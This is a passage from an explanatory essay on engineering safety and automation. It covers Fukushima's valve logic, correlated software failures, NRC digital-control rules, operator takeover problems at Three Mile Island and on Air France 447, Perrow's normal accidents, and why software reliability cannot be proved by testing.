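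This design was sensible for a real break. The pipes carried steam straight from the reactor, so a break outside the containment would have released steam and drained the reactor of water. But in a complete power failure, closing the valves shut off the only cooling system that could have kept running without power. *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter* calls it a "fail-dangerous system" in that situation. Designers have to choose one position for a valve to take when its signal disappears, and they can only choose the one that is safest in the accident they have in mind.

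The valves were also only partly fail-safe, like the Deepwater Horizon's deadman, because closing them took electricity. A valve whose motor lost power first stayed where it was. A valve whose detection circuit lost power first began to close, which took 20 to 30 seconds. The result therefore depended on the order in which water reached the panels. The best reconstruction is in Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014), by Japan's new regulator. (TEPCO is the plant's owner.)

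| Valves | Motor supply | Just before the power failed | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A and 4A | Alternating current | Open | Unclear |
| 2A | Direct current | Open | Closed by the logic |
| 3A | Direct current | Probably closed by operators | Closed |
| 1B and 4B | Alternating current | Open | Probably still open |
| 2B | Direct current | Open | Closed by the logic |
| 3B | Direct current | Closed by operators | Closed |

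If all the power had failed at the same instant, the logic could not have closed any valves.

It is uncertain how much the logic mattered. In *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, the Japanese government's investigation committee inferred from the pressure records that the operators had closed valve 3A just before the power failed. If so, condenser A would have been off anyway until somebody reopened that valve. The committee also found that the operators had not yet realized that a power failure would close the other valves, and that the site's superintendent expected the condenser to be working. At 17:15, engineers at the plant calculated that the fuel would be exposed in an hour. About an hour later, some indicator lights came back on, showing that valves 2A and 3A were closed, and an operator opened both.

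Even then the condenser did little. The government committee thought the two inner valves were barely open, while the Japanese parliament's inquiry thought hydrogen from the damaged fuel had blocked the tubes. The Nuclear Regulation Authority could not settle the question. The evidence therefore shows that the logic closed two valves that should have stayed open, but not that Unit 1 would have avoided a meltdown if they had.

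### Was it the tsunami?

The tsunami was largely to blame for the Fukushima disaster. Better valve logic at Unit 1 would not have prevented a major accident, because Units 2 and 3 had no isolation condensers and melted down too. It might have given workers a few more hours. That could have helped the other units, because the hydrogen explosion at Unit 1 the next afternoon damaged cables and hoses that workers had laid for them.

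The tsunami was a common cause that defeated diversity as well as redundancy. Units 2 and 4 each had an air-cooled diesel that did not need seawater pumps. Both diesels stood in another building and stayed dry, but water flooded the electrical room in that building's basement, so they could not deliver power. Unit 6's air-cooled diesel kept running and saved Units 5 and 6. At Unit 3, the battery power panel happened to stay dry, so the steam-driven cooling worked for more than a day. People had decided where to put the panels, and no controller did anything wrong when the water reached them. Only the valve logic at Unit 1 counts as superstupidity under the strict definition.

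A broader objection is that reactor protection has a very good record. Okamoto (2021) notes in *Discussion on Station Blackout* that the earthquake affected 14 reactors along the coast, and all 11 that were running shut down automatically. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years in total, and failures to shut down on demand have been extremely rare. But at Salem in New Jersey in 1983, both breakers that should have shut down the reactor automatically stuck, and an operator shut it down by hand within half a minute. At Chernobyl in 1986, the emergency shutdown first increased the power, because the control rods had graphite sections that displaced water from the bottom of the core.

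The record justifies a lot of confidence in conventional protection systems, especially for the simple job of inserting the rods. It is weaker evidence about the digital systems replacing them. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) found that the reliability of these digital systems is still hard to quantify, partly because there is little operating experience.

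### Programs that fail together

Four computers with the same program will all make the same mistake when they get the same input. For programming errors, then, $\beta$ is close to 100%, and extra copies hardly help. A possible remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write $N$ programs from one specification and the computers vote. It works well if the programs fail independently, and this was a common assumption until 1986, when Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported a test of it. (Leveson is the engineer who later argued that most software accidents begin with flawed requirements.)

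Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities, working separately, write a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases.

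| Programs failing on the same case | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more | About 126 | 1,255 |
| Three or more | Fewer than 1 | 704 |

The expected numbers follow from the programs' individual failure rates. In two cases, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and the shared ones were mostly subtle. For example, several programmers tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of 180 degrees, and forgot that the points also lie on a line when the angle is zero. Programmers who had never met made the same mistakes because some parts of the problem were harder than others, not because of the specification.

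Voting still cut the failure rate by a factor of about 17, from 0.07% of cases for an average single program to about 0.004% for groups of three. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have cut it by a factor of more than 600.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students attacked the experiment. They called the programming process casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small to allow much diversity. They also cited their own study, in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. They added that faults that look different can still make programs fail together, so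 counting identical faults does not test independence.

Knight and Leveson had the stronger case. Their critics had not tested for independence, and a later NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson. The critics were right that students writing a few hundred lines are a poor stand-in for professionals building a flight computer or a reactor trip system. But nobody has shown that professionals' mistakes are independent, and it may be impossible to show this at the reliability such systems need. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment could justify assuming independence at that level of reliability.

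Cost used to limit the method, since $N$ programs cost about $N$ times as much as one. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and people have started experimenting with many versions again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Versions from a single model might well share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

### Rules for digital reactor controls

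The NRC has had a policy on common-cause failures in digital controls since 1993. According to the American Nuclear Society, an expert committee judged the NRC's position on software correct but advised the agency to keep revisiting the guidance. The commission approved the current version in May 2023, and Veil's *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2023) gives the text.

A company that wants to install a digital system must identify and analyze the ways one fault could disable several functions. For each, it must show that the failure can be reasonably prevented or mitigated, or that it is "not risk significant". If it cannot, it must provide a backup that is unlikely to fail for the same reason. The backup can be manual if people would have time to use it. The control room must also have displays and manual controls that are independent of the digital system, unless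 the company proposes another arrangement that is equally safe.

The main change in 2023 was the wider use of risk estimates. In Dorman's *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2022), the NRC's staff had asked for an approach under which some plants might need no diverse automatic backup. There are good reasons to allow this, since a backup is one more device that can act at the wrong moment, and a rule that makes upgrades too difficult keeps aging equipment in service. Liu and Ma (2026), in *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, expect digital controls to significantly improve reliability and monitoring, but they describe common-cause failures as a challenge to assess. A company that calls such a failure insignificant therefore needs a value for something like $\beta$, and there is little data on software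 to base it on.

The rules are still changing. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor regulations in September 2026. In November it published draft guidance on whether a plant may replace its reactor protection system with a digital one without asking the NRC first. A long-standing regulation lets plants make some changes without prior approval, but many owners had read the existing guidance as excluding this one. *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (Headwaters Wire, 2026) reports that the NRC now calls this a "mistaken impression" and wants to delete the wording. Owners would still have to assess the risk of a common-cause failure in the software, but for upgrades that qualify, the NRC would no longer have to approve that assessment before the new system goes into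 use. The draft is open for comment until about 20 December.

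## People who must take over when automation stops

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts a manual backup for a digital control system if people would have time to use it. Other industries also rely on a person as the last safeguard, such as the pilot who takes over when the autopilot disconnects. But because automation makes these takeovers rare, people don't get the practice they need to do them well.

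### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in process plants and cockpits. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

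Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Much of the skill lies in judging the size and timing of each correction, and it fades without use. In a simple model, the operator sees an error $e_n$ and makes a correction of $k$ times that error, leaving

$$e_{n+1} = (1-k)\,e_n$$

With $k = 1$, the error disappears in one step. With $k = 1.5$, the operator overshoots by half the original error, but later corrections soon shrink it. Above $k = 2$, each correction leaves a larger error in the opposite direction. An operator who is out of practice may misjudge $k$, and so may a skilled one if the machine has begun to respond more strongly than usual.

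The operator also needs to understand the process and know its current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. An operator who takes over because of an alarm doesn't have that time.

Watching the system is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a computer is used because it makes decisions faster than a person can, a person also cannot check those decisions as the computer makes them.

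Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most spending on training.

### Bias, awareness and modes

Later researchers named one of these problems automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated aid, even when it gives no alert, without checking other evidence. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with an aid that was set to fail on certain events. Students with the aid caught 59% of those events, while students without it caught 97%, although both groups had the same working instruments. The Ohio operators in 2003 made a similar mistake when they assumed the grid was normal because no alarms sounded.

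Loss of situation awareness means no longer knowing what a system is doing and where it is heading. In mode confusion, a person is wrong about which mode a machine is in, so a familiar action has an unexpected effect. On the Airbus A320, one knob set either the angle of descent or the rate of descent, depending on the mode. Before a crash that killed 87 people near Strasbourg in 1992, the crew probably meant to select an angle of 3.3 degrees but selected 3,300 feet a minute, a descent roughly four times as steep.

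### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Within about ten seconds, pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened, and the control rods shut the reactor down. The valve should have closed again a few seconds later, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only whether the controls were sending power to open the valve. When it went out, the operators thought the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for well over two hours before somebody closed a second valve in the same line.

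Emergency pumps started automatically after about two minutes, and within a few more minutes the operators had cut back their flow. They had been trained never to let the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, fill completely, and its gauge showed the level rising. This was because water was boiling elsewhere in the system and the leak was at the top of the tank. No instrument measured the water level in the core. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. About half of the core eventually melted, though little radiation escaped and nobody is known to have died from it.

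The accident fits only part of Bainbridge's argument. The operators had not lost a skill through disuse, because their training had never covered this kind of leak. The accident better fits her remark that it is ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them "to provide intelligence". The operators were also wrong to override the automatic control of the pumps. The president's commission on the accident concluded that it would have been a minor incident if they had left the emergency cooling on.

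In 1977, a crew at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had also cut back emergency cooling while a relief valve was stuck open. They found the leak after about 20 minutes, with the reactor at low power, and the core was not damaged. Because two crews made the same mistake, the training and the instruments are more likely causes than the individuals, so more automation is not necessarily the remedy.

### Air France 447

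On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board crashed into the Atlantic. This accident is closer to what Bainbridge described. The timeline comes from BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2:02 | The captain leaves the cockpit to rest |
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects |
| 2:10:36 | The airspeed on the left display is valid again |
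| 2:10:51 | The continuous stall warning starts |
| About 2:11:45 | The warning stops, seconds after the captain returns |
| About 2:12:17 | A pilot pushes the nose down, and the warning soon returns |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea |

Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. When the readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall. The copilot in the right seat took over and, as the aircraft rolled to the right, moved the stick almost fully from side to side. In this mode the A330 responds more sharply in roll, so a normal correction was too large, as with a high $k$ in the model above. The copilot also pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds.

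The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, lost speed and stalled. The other copilot noticed the climb and asked several times for a descent, but got only a partial correction. Neither copilot used the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which is to hold a set pitch and thrust until the readings return. The aircraft had been flying level at about 2.5 degrees nose-up, and the left display was wrong for only 29 seconds, so it would probably have kept flying safely with very little input.

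On Air France Flight 447, the stall warning sounded for 54 seconds without a break, and the pilots never mentioned it, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. It stopped because the software treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the measured airspeed was below 60 knots. By then the angle of attack was over 40 degrees and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The warning was silent during much of the stall, and when the copilot correctly pushed the nose down, the speed readings became valid again and the warning came back. Nobody can tell how far this misled the crew, but the 60-knot requirement was flawed. *Flying* magazine reported that the BEA recommended reviewing how stall warnings work at very low airspeeds.

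The copilot at the controls had flown 368 hours in the previous six months, with 18 takeoffs and 16 landings. Five minutes of hand flying during each would add up to less than three hours, or under 1% of the total. Almost none of it would have been at cruising height, where thin air makes an aircraft handle differently. All three pilots had recently done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed, but the BEA found that the copilots had never practised that procedure, or flying by hand, at high altitude. The problem was therefore partly a lack of training, not only faded skill.

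The BEA reviewed more than a dozen other cases in which A330s or similar A340s lost their airspeed readings in cruise, and none of those aircraft crashed. That is too few cases to estimate a failure rate reliably, and far too few to show that human takeover meets the 1-in-100 limit that Norway sets for blowout preventers.

The crew also should not have faced the problem. According to AVweb, Airbus and Air France already knew the probes were deficient, and modifications had begun two days before the crash. The European regulator had studied the icing and decided not to require the modifications.

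### What experiments have found

Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. They ranked systems by degree of automation, which rises as a machine goes from gathering information to analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. More automation improved performance when everything worked and, less clearly, reduced workload. But it also lowered people's situation awareness and made them perform worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once a system went from analyzing information to choosing actions.

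The analysis mainly compared the statistical significance of results, so it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. Many of the experiments also used simplified tasks. In 2020 Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reported that professional operators in a realistic nuclear control room simulator did not show the expected trade-off. The effect is probably real, but it may be weaker among experts who have plenty of other information.

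Stephen Casner and colleagues tested skill loss more directly in 2014, with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly adequate, though they seldom practised it. They had much more trouble tracking their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognizing failed instruments. This suggests that Bainbridge was right about skill loss in general, but that thinking skills fade more than manual ones.

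More recent evidence comes from medicine and programming. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths during colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, 1,443 in total. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study was observational, and a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain some of the drop. If the AI was the cause, though, the doctors' skill at finding adenomas declined considerably within three months.

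In 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library and gave half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. The result is closer to Bainbridge's worry that later generations may never acquire the skill. However, the experiment measured learning over only one session.

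Takeover times also vary a lot. In a 2017 driving simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. A system designed for the average driver would have given some of them too little time.

### Do people cause more accidents than they prevent?

When a person prevents an accident, there is usually no accident report. The statistic that human error contributes to 70% or 80% of aircraft accidents, often cited as a reason to remove the human, therefore counts only people's failures. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that people's ability to vary what they do is an "indispensable asset", and that training, procedures and automation would seldom work without it. Operators at Forsmark and Salem stepped in successfully when automatic protection failed, and the crew who flew the Lion Air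 aircraft the night before it crashed stopped MCAS and landed safely.

A handful of rescues cannot show that people do more good than harm overall, though. If people have to act $f$ times a year and fail with probability $p$ each time, the expected number of accidents a year is

$$f\,p$$

In a hypothetical manual plant, operators make 1,000 important corrections a year and fail at 1 in 10,000 of them, which results in 0.1 accidents a year. After automation, they take over once a year and fail 1 time in 20. They are now 500 times as likely to fail at each intervention, but the plant has only 0.05 accidents a year, leaving aside any that the automation causes by itself. Every one of those 0.05 accidents a year would also involve human error.

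So Bainbridge can be right about takeovers even if automation makes the plant safer. Aviation seems to follow this pattern. Fatal accident rates fell greatly as automation spread, and Airbus's statistics show far fewer fatal losses of control in fly-by-wire airliners than in the previous generation. These figures are a good reason to keep the automation, but $p$ still matters. Reducing the operators' failure rate from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100 would cut the plant's remaining accidents by four fifths.

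### Remedies

Practice is the most obvious remedy. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift, or giving them simulator time where that is impractical. Since 2019 US airlines have had to train pilots to recover from full stalls. Casner's results suggest that pilots should also practise navigating without a map display and dealing with faulty instruments. But a simulator can only reproduce faults that somebody has thought of, so for extreme situations Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies rather than specific responses.

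Displays that show the actual state of the equipment are cheaper. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required a direct indication of whether relief valves were open. The BEA recommended considering an angle-of-attack display for pilots, but on Air France 447 such a display would have needed different software too, because the computers rejected angle-of-attack readings at low speeds. Bainbridge also pointed out that an operator who expects no failure will not look at the display. Even so, showing a valve's actual position instead of the computer's command to it has few disadvantages.

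A gradual handover would give people time to understand the situation. When airspeed readings disagree, an autopilot could hold the last safe pitch and thrust while the crew worked out what had happened. But the automation must make the problem obvious from the start. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a fault by correcting for it until it no longer can. In 1985 the autopilot of a China Airlines Boeing 747 partly compensated for the loss of power in one engine while the aircraft slowed down. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered.

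Some failures develop within seconds, too fast for a person to take over. Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response would do for these, and that nobody should build the process if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. But adding automation also adds flawed requirements. A stall protection might have saved Air France 447, but the A330's protections pitched Qantas flight 72 down when there was no stall.

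People can also make a failure worse while they look for its cause. The writer Nicholas Carr, in Edge's *A Crisis of Control*, describes how new trading software at Knight Capital flooded American stock exchanges with faulty orders in August 2012. The software made over four million deals in the 45 minutes staff took to diagnose and fix the problem. US regulators later found that staff had made the problem worse by removing the new program from the servers where it was working correctly. A tested way to stop all trading at once would have helped more than a faster diagnosis. That remedy suits trading firms and many plants, which can stop operating, but not an aircraft in flight.

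### Can firms still run their plants by hand?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in an essay for Edge, warned that people who depend on such machines risk becoming helpless if the machines ever shut down. One figure seems to show that much of industry has already reached this point: only 15% of organizations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. An industry coalition used it in a report of 17 November 2026, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026). ("OT" is operational technology, the computers and networks that run physical processes, as distinct from office computing.)

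The figure comes from a survey of industrial cybersecurity that SANS (2026), a training company, had presented a week earlier. Zorz (2026) reports in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* that SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could keep up safe production in manual mode, without the central control system, for more than 48 hours. Fifteen percent answered that they were fully capable, 34% that they were partially capable, and 40% did not know, which leaves 11% for all other answers. The survey therefore does not show that 85% of firms cannot do this.

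The large share of "don't know" answers may partly reflect whom SANS asked. Zorz describes the respondents as the people who would run the manual controls, but *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) describes them as IT and security professionals, who might well not know the answer. All the answers are self-assessments. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the survey was sponsored by seven technology vendors, several of which sell tools for monitoring industrial networks.

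Other SANS surveys give much higher figures. In 2023, 56% of organizations surveyed had a documented and practised plan for running their control systems in a reduced or manual way during an attack. In a survey of water facilities, 61% had tested and confirmed that they could operate manually. Neither figure is for a 48-hour period, reduced operation is easier than full production, and a water plant is simpler to run by hand than a refinery. Many firms can probably manage for a while, but far fewer can be confident of continuing beyond 48 hours.

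SANS also surveyed senior security executives, and every one who answered expected production to continue after an attack on the office computers. Hinton cautions that this was a different question and that SANS did not disclose how many executives answered. Few organizations have much evidence for such confidence, since only 29% test their resilience plans at least once a year and 16% have never formally tested them. The executives reported that only 58% of programs require drills to include plant managers and front-line operators, who would have to run the plant by hand.

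## Whether such accidents can be prevented, and how far safety can be proved

Better sensors, more frequent tests and more practice for pilots would each have prevented some of the accidents described so far. But in *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents whatever their managers do, and that extra safeguards can cause new ones. Engineers and social scientists have disputed this ever since. It is also hard to show that a system is safe enough without running it for thousands of years.

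### Normal accidents

Perrow developed the theory after studying Three Mile Island. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if its parts have little slack between them, so a change in one quickly changes the others. Spain's grid, which collapsed 27 seconds after the first large trip, was very tightly coupled.

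A system that is only complex or only tightly coupled is manageable. A university is complex, but a problem in one department can usually wait a few days. An assembly line is tightly coupled, but its failures are easy to foresee. When a system is both, small failures will sometimes combine in unforeseen ways and spread before anyone can work out what is happening. Perrow called this a system accident, or a "normal" accident, because the design makes it bound to happen eventually, even if rarely.

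Perrow argues that better management cannot solve the problem, because complexity and tight coupling need opposite kinds of organization. In a complex system, people on the spot must be free to improvise, since nobody can write a procedure for an unforeseen failure. But a tightly coupled system leaves no time to improvise, so it needs strict central procedures.

Extra safeguards add complexity. A system of $n$ parts has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs that might interact, so 100 parts form 4,950 pairs, and adding one safeguard creates 100 more. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, retell one of Perrow's examples. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that society should give up systems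 whose normal accidents would be catastrophic, including nuclear power.

"Bound to happen" is a weaker claim than it sounds, because it is true of any accident with a constant rate above zero. If accidents happen $\lambda$ times per reactor-year, the chance of at least one in $N$ reactor-years is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda N}$$

About 440 power reactors running for 50 years add up to 22,000 reactor-years. The chance of at least one serious accident in that time is 89% if the rate is one per 10,000 reactor-years, and 20% if it is one per 100,000. Perrow's argument could be right at either rate, but the difference in risk would matter a great deal to most people.

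### Organizations that seldom fail

Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, at Berkeley, and the psychologist Karl Weick studied organizations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They called these high-reliability organizations. Their members expect failure and look for small signs of it. They also check one another's work. On a carrier, for example, at least three people control the setting of the cables that stop a landing aircraft. In an emergency, authority passes to whoever knows most, and even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

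These researchers picked organizations with good records, which weakens their case because other organizations may have the same habits and bad records. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, add that the systems they studied were not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart, which gives them time to correct a mistake, and a carrier in peacetime can postpone a landing. The sailor's authority to call off a landing works because doing so is almost always safe on a carrier. At a busy airport, a pilot who calls off a landing may fly into the path of a departing aircraft.

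Roberts proposed calling an organization reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues object that nearly every organization still in business would qualify. They also point out that carrier landings have a fairly high accident rate.

A better example for the high-reliability school is SUBSAFE, a US Navy program that protects submarines against flooding. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, when the loss of the *Thresher* led it to start SUBSAFE. It has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since. Submarine design also improved over the century, so the program is not the only reason for the better record. Leveson and colleagues regard it as an astounding success but doubt it would transfer easily, because it has a single narrow goal and a navy has no competitors to undercut it.

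### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal. He found many near misses in military records, although the arsenal had seemed to support the high-reliability school because it was run with strict discipline and plenty of money and had had no accidental nuclear explosion.

In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm connected to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was miswired and sounded the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. An officer stopped them by driving a car onto the runway with its lights flashing.

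Sagan concluded that the evidence favored Perrow. Leveson and colleagues reply that the same near misses could show either luck or effective defenses. They are partly right, but nobody had planned a car on the runway as a defense. The records are good evidence that discipline does not remove unforeseen interactions, but weaker evidence that one must eventually cause an explosion.

### Accidents as failures of control

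Leveson agrees with Perrow that complexity and coupling are dangerous, but argues that engineers choose how much of each to build in. Perrow mainly considered redundancy as a remedy, but engineers can also remove a hazard, use a less dangerous material, or separate parts so that a failure in one cannot reach the next.

In Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident happens because nothing adequately enforced a safety constraint, a condition that must hold for the system to stay safe. For a water tank, one constraint is that the pump must not run when the water is near the rim. The controller enforces this from moment to moment. The people who maintain the gauge, the managers who schedule repairs and the regulators who inspect the site also enforce it, less directly.

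Every controller also needs a process model, which is an estimate of the state of the thing it controls. This may be an engineer's mental picture or a single number stored in a computer. At Taum Sauk, the computer's and the operator's estimates of the reservoir's water level were both about four feet too low. Because STAMP counts a wrong process model as a possible cause of an accident, it covers accidents in which no part breaks, such as the loss of the Mars lander whose software wrongly registered that it had landed.

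STAMP also makes the argument about MCAS and Boeing's managers less important. Boeing did not adequately constrain the software, and the FAA did not adequately constrain Boeing. But like the claim that most software accidents come from bad requirements, STAMP is too easy to confirm after an accident, so it is probably better judged as a method of finding hazards than as a falsifiable theory.

### What evidence would separate the theories

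Simple comparisons between industries do little to test Perrow's theory. He classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners have very few accidents. Mining scores lower on both and has always been dangerous. Perrow also admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred some of the scores from how often each industry had accidents, which would make the comparison partly circular.

A fair test would have engineers score designs without seeing their accident records, and then compare accidents per hour among systems with similar hazards. Changes over time would be even more informative. If an organization improves its management but keeps the same equipment, Perrow would expect system accidents to continue at about the same rate, while the high-reliability school would expect far fewer. If it separates tightly connected equipment but keeps the same managers, Perrow would expect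 far fewer system accidents, and the high-reliability school would expect little change.

After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators improved training and shared reports of minor faults. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from several a year per reactor to fewer than one, although the reactors were largely the same. This supports the high-reliability school, but shutdowns are minor events, and meltdowns are too rare for a similar comparison. Evidence from power grids supports Perrow and Leveson on coupling, since cascading failures have stopped at electrical boundaries between grids regardless of who ran the grid on either side.

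Most of the accidents in earlier sections could have been foreseen. Staff at Taum Sauk had seen the gauge pipes move, the gauge at Buncefield had been sticking for months, and Spain's grid had repeatedly exceeded its voltage limits. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 2001 that Three Mile Island was not a normal accident, partly because it had a precursor at Davis-Besse. Qantas flight 72 comes closest to what Perrow described, because two harmless-looking details combined in a way that every review had missed. The evidence supports Perrow's warning about added safeguards, but not the conclusion that management makes no difference.

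### How long a test would take

Suppose that a system fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance that it runs for $T$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To claim with 99% confidence that the rate is below some limit $\lambda_0$, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that a system at the limit would have had only a 1% chance of completing it:

$$e^{-\lambda_0 T} = 0.01, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T = \frac{-\ln 0.01}{\lambda_0} \approx \frac{4.6}{\lambda_0}$$

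For catastrophic failures in an airliner, the allowed rate $\lambda_0$ is one per billion hours, and the required test time $T$ is 4.6 billion hours. One test system would need about 525,000 years to complete it.

Testing many copies at once shortens the test, but not enough to make it practical. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would come after 114 years on average, and a test with reasonable statistical error rates would take 342 years.

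They also checked whether testers could take a shortcut by fixing each bug as they find it, plotting how quickly the failure rate falls, and extending the line. In one program from an earlier experiment, removing six bugs cut the chance of failure on each input from 98% to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, the program would be good enough after 23 bugs were removed. But the remaining bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years.

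Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two reliability researchers in London, reached the same conclusion in 1993 by a different route. A tester who starts out treating every failure rate as equally likely, and then sees $T$ hours without a failure, should put the chance of surviving another $s$ hours at

$$\frac{T}{T+s}$$

A system that has run perfectly for $T$ hours therefore has only an even chance of running perfectly for another $T$. For a 99% chance that a fleet will run without failure for its next 30 million hours, the tester would already need nearly 3 billion failure-free hours. A much stronger claim has to rest on what the tester believed before the test, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone had good enough grounds for such beliefs about software.

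Service experience has the same limits. The A330 and A340 had one pitch-down like that of Qantas flight 72 in 28 million hours. With one failure instead of none, the 4.6 in the formula becomes about 6.6, so the record supports only a claim of less than one failure in about 4 million hours. This is not enough to show that the aircraft met the limit for hazardous failures, one in 10 million hours, even though the observed rate was within it. The earlier record is also weaker evidence for a new software version, because that is a different program.

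The same arithmetic applies to nuclear weapons. About 81 years without an accidental nuclear explosion shows, with 99% confidence, only that such explosions happen less than about once every 18 years on average. This is compatible with both Perrow's theory and its rivals.

### How standards respond

Aviation regulators keep the one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic failures, but they do not ask anyone to show that software meets it. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, the company assigns each program a level from A to E according to the worst failure it could contribute to. A level A program, which could contribute to a catastrophe, has to meet 71 objectives for planning, reviews and tests, compared with 26 for a level D program. The standard states that a level does not imply a failure rate.

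At level A, for example, testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. At Taum Sauk, the program stopped the pumps only if both probes were wet. Three tests would have met this requirement: one with both probes wet, and one with each probe wet alone. The program would have passed all three even though the rule was wrong.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, sets numerical failure limits for four safety integrity levels (SILs), with separate ranges for protection that stays idle until needed and for control that runs continuously. The table also shows how much failure-free operation is needed to show, with 99% confidence, that a system meets the more lenient end of each range.

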